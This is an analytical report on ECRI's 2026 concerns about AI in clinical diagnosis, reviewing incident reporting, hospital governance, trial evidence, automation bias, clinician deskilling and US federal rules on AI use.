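Staff who miss a wrong score, as in the sepsis example, can't report it. Even when they notice a problem, they may not know that AI was involved and may blame something else. Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors center at the health system MedStar, made this point in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). MedStar's reporting system lets staff mark an event as possibly involving AI, but Ratwani called this "a weak solution" that won't catch much. In simulations he cited, 75% of physicians missed an error in an AI-drafted reply to a patient.

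Nicoleta Economou, who runs AI governance at Duke Health, said in the same discussion that AI can repeat one error across many patients and clinicians before anyone recognizes it. Each report may look like an isolated mistake. Duke, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is adding an AI flag to its safety reports and has clinicians who understand AI help review them. It also has an inbox for problems that aren't safety events. These measures should help reviewers connect related reports, but somebody still has to file them. MedStar is working towards regular tests of its AI tools, which wouldn't depend on staff noticing problems.

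ECRI expanded its Problem Reporting Network in August 2026 and asks for reports of any incident in which a clinical or operational AI tool may have contributed to an error or introduced risk, including wrong outputs that staff caught before they reached a patient. Suspicion is enough to file a report. ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate and tell the person who reported the problem what they found. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI sends hazard reports to those affected, including manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators. A guide on ECRI's *Artificial Intelligence Healthcare Resource Hub* explains how to tell whether a device uses AI.

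The low bar for reporting makes sense for finding unknown problems. Investigating them may be harder than with older equipment, because a chatbot may give a different answer the next day, while a broken pump can be taken apart by engineers. ECRI also uses the reports for both of its annual lists. If AI reports increase in 2027, it will be partly because ECRI asked for them.

ECRI also publicizes a poll from a webinar on AI risks, in which 7% of attendees knew of an instance at their facility where AI could have contributed to an incident that caused or might have caused harm. The poll supports very few conclusions, partly because ECRI doesn't give the number of respondents, and 7% could be two people out of 29 or 70 out of 1,000. People who attend a webinar on AI risks aren't typical of hospital staff, and several may work at the same hospital. The question also covered both actual and potential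 harm, and AI's role only had to be possible. Some of the other 93% may work at facilities that had incidents they didn't hear about.

### What ECRI leaves open

The most serious omission is that ECRI does not specify who has the authority to stop a tool. It says that a policy should cover how to investigate and address problems, but does not say whether a radiologist on a night shift may switch the software off or must wait for the committee. Staff also need a way to work without the software, so *Patient Safety AI Considerations for Health Care Systems* (2024), guidance on generative AI from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), tells governance bodies to develop downtime procedures.

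ECRI also sets no minimum accuracy, no maximum gap between groups and no schedule for retesting. It could have told organizations to choose their own limits before they test. Using the same limits for every tool would be a mistake, because missing a stroke is worse than misjudging who will skip an appointment.

ECRI doesn't estimate how many staff or hours its advice requires. Experts cited in Fierce Healthcare's *Healthcare industry needs to get a grip on AI governance in 2025* said that usually only large academic centers and other well-funded organizations can keep monitoring AI performance. Small and rural hospitals lack the staff, the budget, and the data. A hospital that treats 50 strokes a year would need more than two decades to collect the 1,100 in the example. For these hospitals, sharing test results with others is probably more realistic than independently doing everything ECRI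 recommends.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, which develops practices for using AI in healthcare, released *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, guidance that handles some of this better. It says that AI governance can use existing quality and safety structures and doesn't need a standalone team. It also says that hospitals should check tools that drive clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork. They should settle who does the monitoring when they negotiate the contract, and ask whether the supplier will test the tool on a sample that resembles their own patients.

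The two bodies also want someone with technical expertise to lead the work and want the hospital's board to get regular updates. Their advice on data security is more detailed than that in ECRI's annual lists, and covers encryption and what suppliers may do with exported data. They are vaguer about consent, asking for it only "where and when relevant". Like ECRI, they prefer confidential reporting to an outside body, and they name patient safety organizations as one option. They don't specify how frequent "more often" should be for monitoring, but they planned to follow their advice with practical playbooks and a voluntary certification, which would give hospitals a more specific standard to meet.

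Some hospital boards are paying attention to ECRI. The agenda in Tahoe Forest Hospital's *2026-05-27 Board Quality Committee Meeting* (2026) lists the 2026 Concerns twice, once for discussion and once as board education. A one-page handout turns the ten concerns into general advice such as "strengthen governance and accountability" and doesn't mention AI. Elsewhere in the packet, a team working to improve follow-up of unexpected scan findings plans to explore its medical records supplier's AI tools as a next step. ECRI's advice is meant for this kind of purchase, but the packet doesn't show whether the hospital has a committee or a test ready for it.

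There is little evidence that these recommendations reduce harm. ECRI cites sources for only two of its 14 recommendations in 2026: a Harvard Medical School article on AI and health equity, and a 2017 paper on teaching critical thinking in intensive care. *Toward a responsible future* (2024), a paper on AI that supports clinical decisions, noted a lack of established methods for evaluating these tools and reporting the harm they cause. Without such methods, it is hard to compare hospitals that govern AI well with those that don't.

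Counting incident reports wouldn't show whether governance works, because a hospital that trains its staff to recognize AI errors will record more of them. A better study would introduce governance at different hospitals at different times and have outside reviewers check patients' records for missed diagnoses, including unreported ones. Until someone runs that study, the case for local validation is stronger than the case for the other measures, because local validation can reveal a problem like the one in group B before the tool affects any patients.

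## Why did AI in diagnosis rank first in 2026, and how good is the evidence?

ECRI argues that AI can prevent missed diagnoses, but that clinicians who trust it too much will cause new ones. The argument is sound, but some of ECRI's evidence is poor. Its most striking number comes from software that predicts death rather than diagnosing disease, and another comes from chatbots that are now out of date. Later trials show that AI helps doctors find more cancers and precancerous growths. It is less clear that AI helps them with open-ended diagnosis, and experiments show that doctors often follow it when it is wrong. ECRI also incorrectly states that no federal regulations govern AI use.

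### From missing rules to misplaced trust

Between 2025 and 2026, ECRI's concern shifted from organizations that had no rules for AI toward how doctors use AI's answers. AI is meant to reduce diagnostic errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, cites an estimate that these errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people a year in the United States. ECRI says AI could help by retrieving data, reducing mental load and countering biases in a doctor's thinking. But many AI systems answer every question, even those they can't answer well, so a doctor may not realize that an answer is wrong.

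Governance is still part of the remedy. ECRI warns in *Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma*, its summary of the entry, that organizations without strong governance, oversight and training may create the conditions for misdiagnosis. This makes sense because the hospital chooses the tool and decides how much time the doctor has to check its output.

ECRI doesn't explain why this concern outranked the loss of rural healthcare, and the entry gives no count of patients harmed by AI diagnosis. As evidence that the problem is growing, the entry relies on an American Medical Association survey in which the share of physicians using AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. *Physician sentiments around the use of AI in health care* (2025), the survey report, counts physicians as users if they used AI for at least one of 15 tasks, such as billing notes or translation. Only 12% of the 1,183 respondents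 used it to assist diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

*More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reported that the overall figure was 81% by 2026. Nearly 40% of physicians were using AI to summarize research and standards of care, according to the AMA. Some presumably do this while diagnosing patients, so the 12% may have understated AI's influence on diagnosis. Even so, the survey ECRI cites shows rapid growth in the use of AI for paperwork and research summaries, and almost none in its use for diagnosis.

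### The studies ECRI cites

ECRI says that machine learning models failed to recognize 66% of critical or deteriorating conditions and injuries in synthesized cases. The figure comes from Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*. They mainly tested models that use 48 hours of measurements to predict whether an intensive care patient will die in the hospital, which is prognosis rather than diagnosis. The models, none of which was a chatbot, included logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and a neural network with 7,569 adjustable parameters, while even small chatbots have billions.

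The researchers started with real patients who had survived and had healthy readings. They changed one or more readings, for example by moving blood pressure into a dangerous range, and checked whether the model predicted a high risk of death. They made 177,507 cases this way. Two doctors reviewed 18 of them, and the team labeled the rest using published ranges for vital signs.

The 66% figure from Pias and colleagues applies to injuries, not to all critical conditions. Results on the other tests varied widely. When several vital signs were abnormal at once, the three main models identified 6%, 46% and 69% of cases. The study is a useful warning about risk scores, because a model trained on few patients with extreme readings may not learn that those readings are dangerous. But many real patients survive a dangerous reading, so some predictions counted as failures may have been reasonable.

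The Epic Sepsis Model would have been a better example. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, an outside test on 38,455 real hospitalizations then found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors seeing one alert at a time had little chance of noticing how often it was wrong.

ECRI's other main example does concern diagnosis. Flaharty and colleagues tested ten large language models, the technology behind chatbots, on 63 genetic conditions. NHGRI, the US genome research institute where Flaharty worked, summarized the results in 2024 in *Leading AI models struggle to identify genetic conditions from patient-written descriptions*. On short, textbook-style lists of symptoms, initial accuracy ranged from 21% to 90%, and GPT-4 did best. When patients described their own conditions,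 the best model was right 21% of the time and the worst 1%.

ECRI describes the harder test as a conversation with a simulated patient, but NHGRI says that real patients wrote the descriptions. Many of these patients had extremely rare diseases, which made the test harder. The wording also made it harder, because accuracy improved when the researchers asked about the same diseases in the standard format. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages don't measure the accuracy of the chatbots doctors use now.

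### Newer studies

More recent systems work much better with patients' own accounts. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Google's experimental system AMIE took medical histories by text chat from patients with urgent concerns at a primary care clinic. Its lists of possible diagnoses were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors, although AMIE couldn't see the patients' records.

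AI has also done well on real emergency department records. Adam Rodman, whose 2023 study ECRI cites as evidence that AI sometimes outperforms doctors, helped run a larger test of OpenAI's o1-preview at a Boston hospital. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reported that the model outperformed two experienced physicians using only the records available at the time. According to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), the AI was correct or close to correct 67% of the time, compared with 55% for the physicians.

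*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) argues that text-only comparisons favor the AI, since doctors normally see and examine their patients. That is a good reason not to replace the doctor, but it matters less if the AI gives a second opinion on the chart. OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, so current models may do even better.

A model that diagnoses well alone may still not help a doctor much, so the most useful studies compare clinicians with and without AI. The table includes three trials that Sánchez describes, one each on breast screening, colonoscopy and written cases. It also includes a Danish trial on detecting adenomas, which are bowel growths that can become cancer (*Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, 2025), and a Kenyan trial (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary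 care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening, Sweden, 105,934 women | Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Colonoscopy, 685 patients | Patients with an adenoma found | 40.4% | 54.8% |
| Colonoscopy, Denmark, 795 patients | Patients with an adenoma found | 46.6% | 59.1% |
| Written cases, 50 physicians, GPT-4 | Median reasoning score | 74% | 76% |
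| Primary care, Kenya, 9,691 patients, GPT-4o | Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.0% | 2.2% |

The evidence is strongest for AI that analyzes images and video. In the Swedish trial, AI cut the work of reading scans by 44%, and cancers found between screenings were no more common than without AI. But none of these screening trials measured deaths from cancer.

In the trial of written cases, GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, but access to it barely improved doctors' scores. The trial was too small to rule out a gain of up to eight percentage points, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Still, the result shows that doctors can fail to benefit from a tool that diagnoses better than they do.

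The Kenyan evidence is closer to ordinary practice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covered 39,849 visits to clinics run by one provider, Penda Health. Clinicians with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits. Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomized trial of an almost identical tool at the same provider. Reviewers again judged diagnoses appropriate more often with AI, but treatment failures did not differ significantly. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the plausible effect ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

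The newer studies weaken ECRI's warning that AI struggles with open-ended diagnosis, but they do little to address its warning about rare diseases, for which training data may be scarce. Bias can also persist in a capable model. One widely used type of algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Because Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, it overlooked many who needed help. A more capable model would have predicted costs more accurately, but costs would still have been a misleading measure of need.

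### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation over one's own judgment or other evidence. A doctor may start from a wrong suggestion and look for signs that support it, or may stop looking because the machine flagged nothing.

Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on the first of these. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions lowered the share of mammograms rated correctly from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

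In an eye-tracking study, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. They caught a median of 71% of the cancers the AI missed when reading without it, and 39% when reading with it.

These are large effects, but the researchers deliberately included far more errors than a good tool would make. The total harm depends on how often the AI is wrong. If very experienced readers lose 37 percentage points of accuracy on the cases where it errs, an AI that is wrong 30% of the time lowers their overall accuracy by about 11 points. One that is wrong 2% of the time lowers it by less than one point, which its correct suggestions could easily outweigh. Better models therefore reduce the harm from automation bias even if doctors are just as prone to it. But doctors have little reason to keep checking a tool that is nearly always right.

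Training may not be enough to stop physicians from following wrong AI advice. In a randomized trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with a chatbot. Those who received deliberately wrong advice in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the others. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. In another experiment, physicians did about equally badly whether the same wrong advice was attributed to AI or to a human expert, so the problem is partly how doctors take advice from anyone.

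Sánchez suggests that how much AI helps depends on how easily a doctor can check it. An endoscopist can look again at a spot the software has marked, but a doctor checking a chatbot's diagnosis of a complicated illness has to redo most of the reasoning. This would explain why AI has helped more with images than with written cases, though nobody has tested this directly.

### Loss of skill

Besides automation bias, which affects decisions made with AI, relying on the software could make doctors worse at working without it, because they may get less practice at finding things themselves. In the AMA's 2026 survey, 88% of physicians worried about this loss of skill, according to the urgent care journal JUCM. ECRI also fears that trainees may never learn the skills.

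The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centers that introduced AI for colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The drop is worrying, but something other than the introduction of AI may explain it, such as a change in which patients had a colonoscopy without AI. The study had no comparison group of centers that never introduced AI.

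*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The study followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use. The table shows how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
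|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

With adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The inexperienced endoscopists benefited from the AI while using it, but the study did not show that they learned from it.

The Norwegian results make a general loss of skill as large as the Polish one less likely, but they don't rule out a smaller one. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The study also didn't count polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in endoscopists' ability to spot the smallest growths. Much of AI's benefit in the 685-patient trial came from adenomas of 5 mm or less. The experienced group found no more polyps with AI, so they may never have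 come to depend on it.

The earlier Penda study suggests the opposite. Among clinicians who had the tool, the share of visits in which the AI's first response was a red alert, its most serious warning, fell from 45% to 35%. They may have learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered alerts, but they may also have learned to word their notes so that they triggered fewer alerts.

All this evidence covers only a few settings and short periods, so it can't show whether a doctor who trains with AI for ten years will be able to work without it.

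### When the AI is right and the doctor is wrong

ECRI's advice that clinicians defer to their own judgment when they doubt the AI will cause errors if the AI is usually more accurate.

Suppose the AI correctly diagnoses 67 of 100 emergency patients and the doctor 55, as in the o1-preview study, and that both are right about 45 (an invented number). Then only the AI is right about 22 patients, and only the doctor is right about 10. A doctor who always follows the AI gets 67 right, and one who could always tell which of them was right would get 77. To do better than following the AI, the doctor has to choose correctly in more than 22 of the 32 cases where only one of them is right.

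Clinicians in the Kenyan trial often failed to follow good AI advice in full when they should have. Independent physicians reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised a red alert. They rated its advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, and the reviewers judged 716 of the clinicians' decisions to follow or not follow it unjustified. Even if those 716 included all 195 cases of full compliance and all 82 cases in which the advice was not rated definitely or mostly good, clinicians would still have wrongly failed to follow good advice in full in at least 439 cases.

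These clinicians had three-year diplomas, not medical degrees, and red alerts are designed to mark cases where the AI detects a serious problem. Specialists may well do better. But the trial shows that ignoring good advice is also dangerous, and ECRI's entry barely discusses that risk.

A better rule would depend on how the tool performed in the hospital's tests. If it did worse than the hospital's doctors, they should need strong reasons to follow it. If it did better, a disagreement should lead to another test or a second reader. Doctors could also record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which would reveal disagreements and might reduce automation bias.

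### Are there really no federal rules?

ECRI says physicians' liability for AI-related errors is uncertain because "there are no federal regulations or legislation governing AI use". It cites an April 2025 article on malpractice from the trade news site Healthcare Brew. Taken literally, the quoted statement was wrong when ECRI wrote it.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many AI diagnostic tools as medical devices. In 2018, it authorized the first autonomous one, which detects eye disease caused by diabetes. Pias and colleagues note this authorization in the paper that ECRI cites for its 66% figure. The FDA still oversaw such devices in December 2026, when ECRI announced its contract to help monitor them.

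The FDA's oversight has gaps. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that makes recommendations to clinicians, if they can review the basis for a recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. Tools that analyze medical images don't qualify. The exemption relies on doctors to check the software when they can, and the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that they will. The FDA also generally doesn't regulate how doctors use a product.

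A second federal rule applies to organizations that use AI. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted it in 2024 to prohibit discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", a term that includes AI. From May 2025, healthcare organizations that receive federal funds had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use factors such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. This requirement was in force when ECRI was gathering sources for the entry in October 2025, but hospitals should check whether it has changed since.

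No federal law settles who is liable when a doctor relies on a wrong AI diagnosis, and ECRI would have been right to say so. State law mainly governs malpractice and usually compares a doctor's conduct with accepted practice, which is still changing for AI. A doctor could be sued for following bad AI advice or for ignoring good advice. In the AMA's 2026 survey, physicians ranked clear liability rules first among the regulatory steps that would make them trust AI, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AMA Survey* (2026). ECRI's wording could do harm if a hospital board takes it to mean that the hospital has no federal duty to check its AI tools for discrimination.
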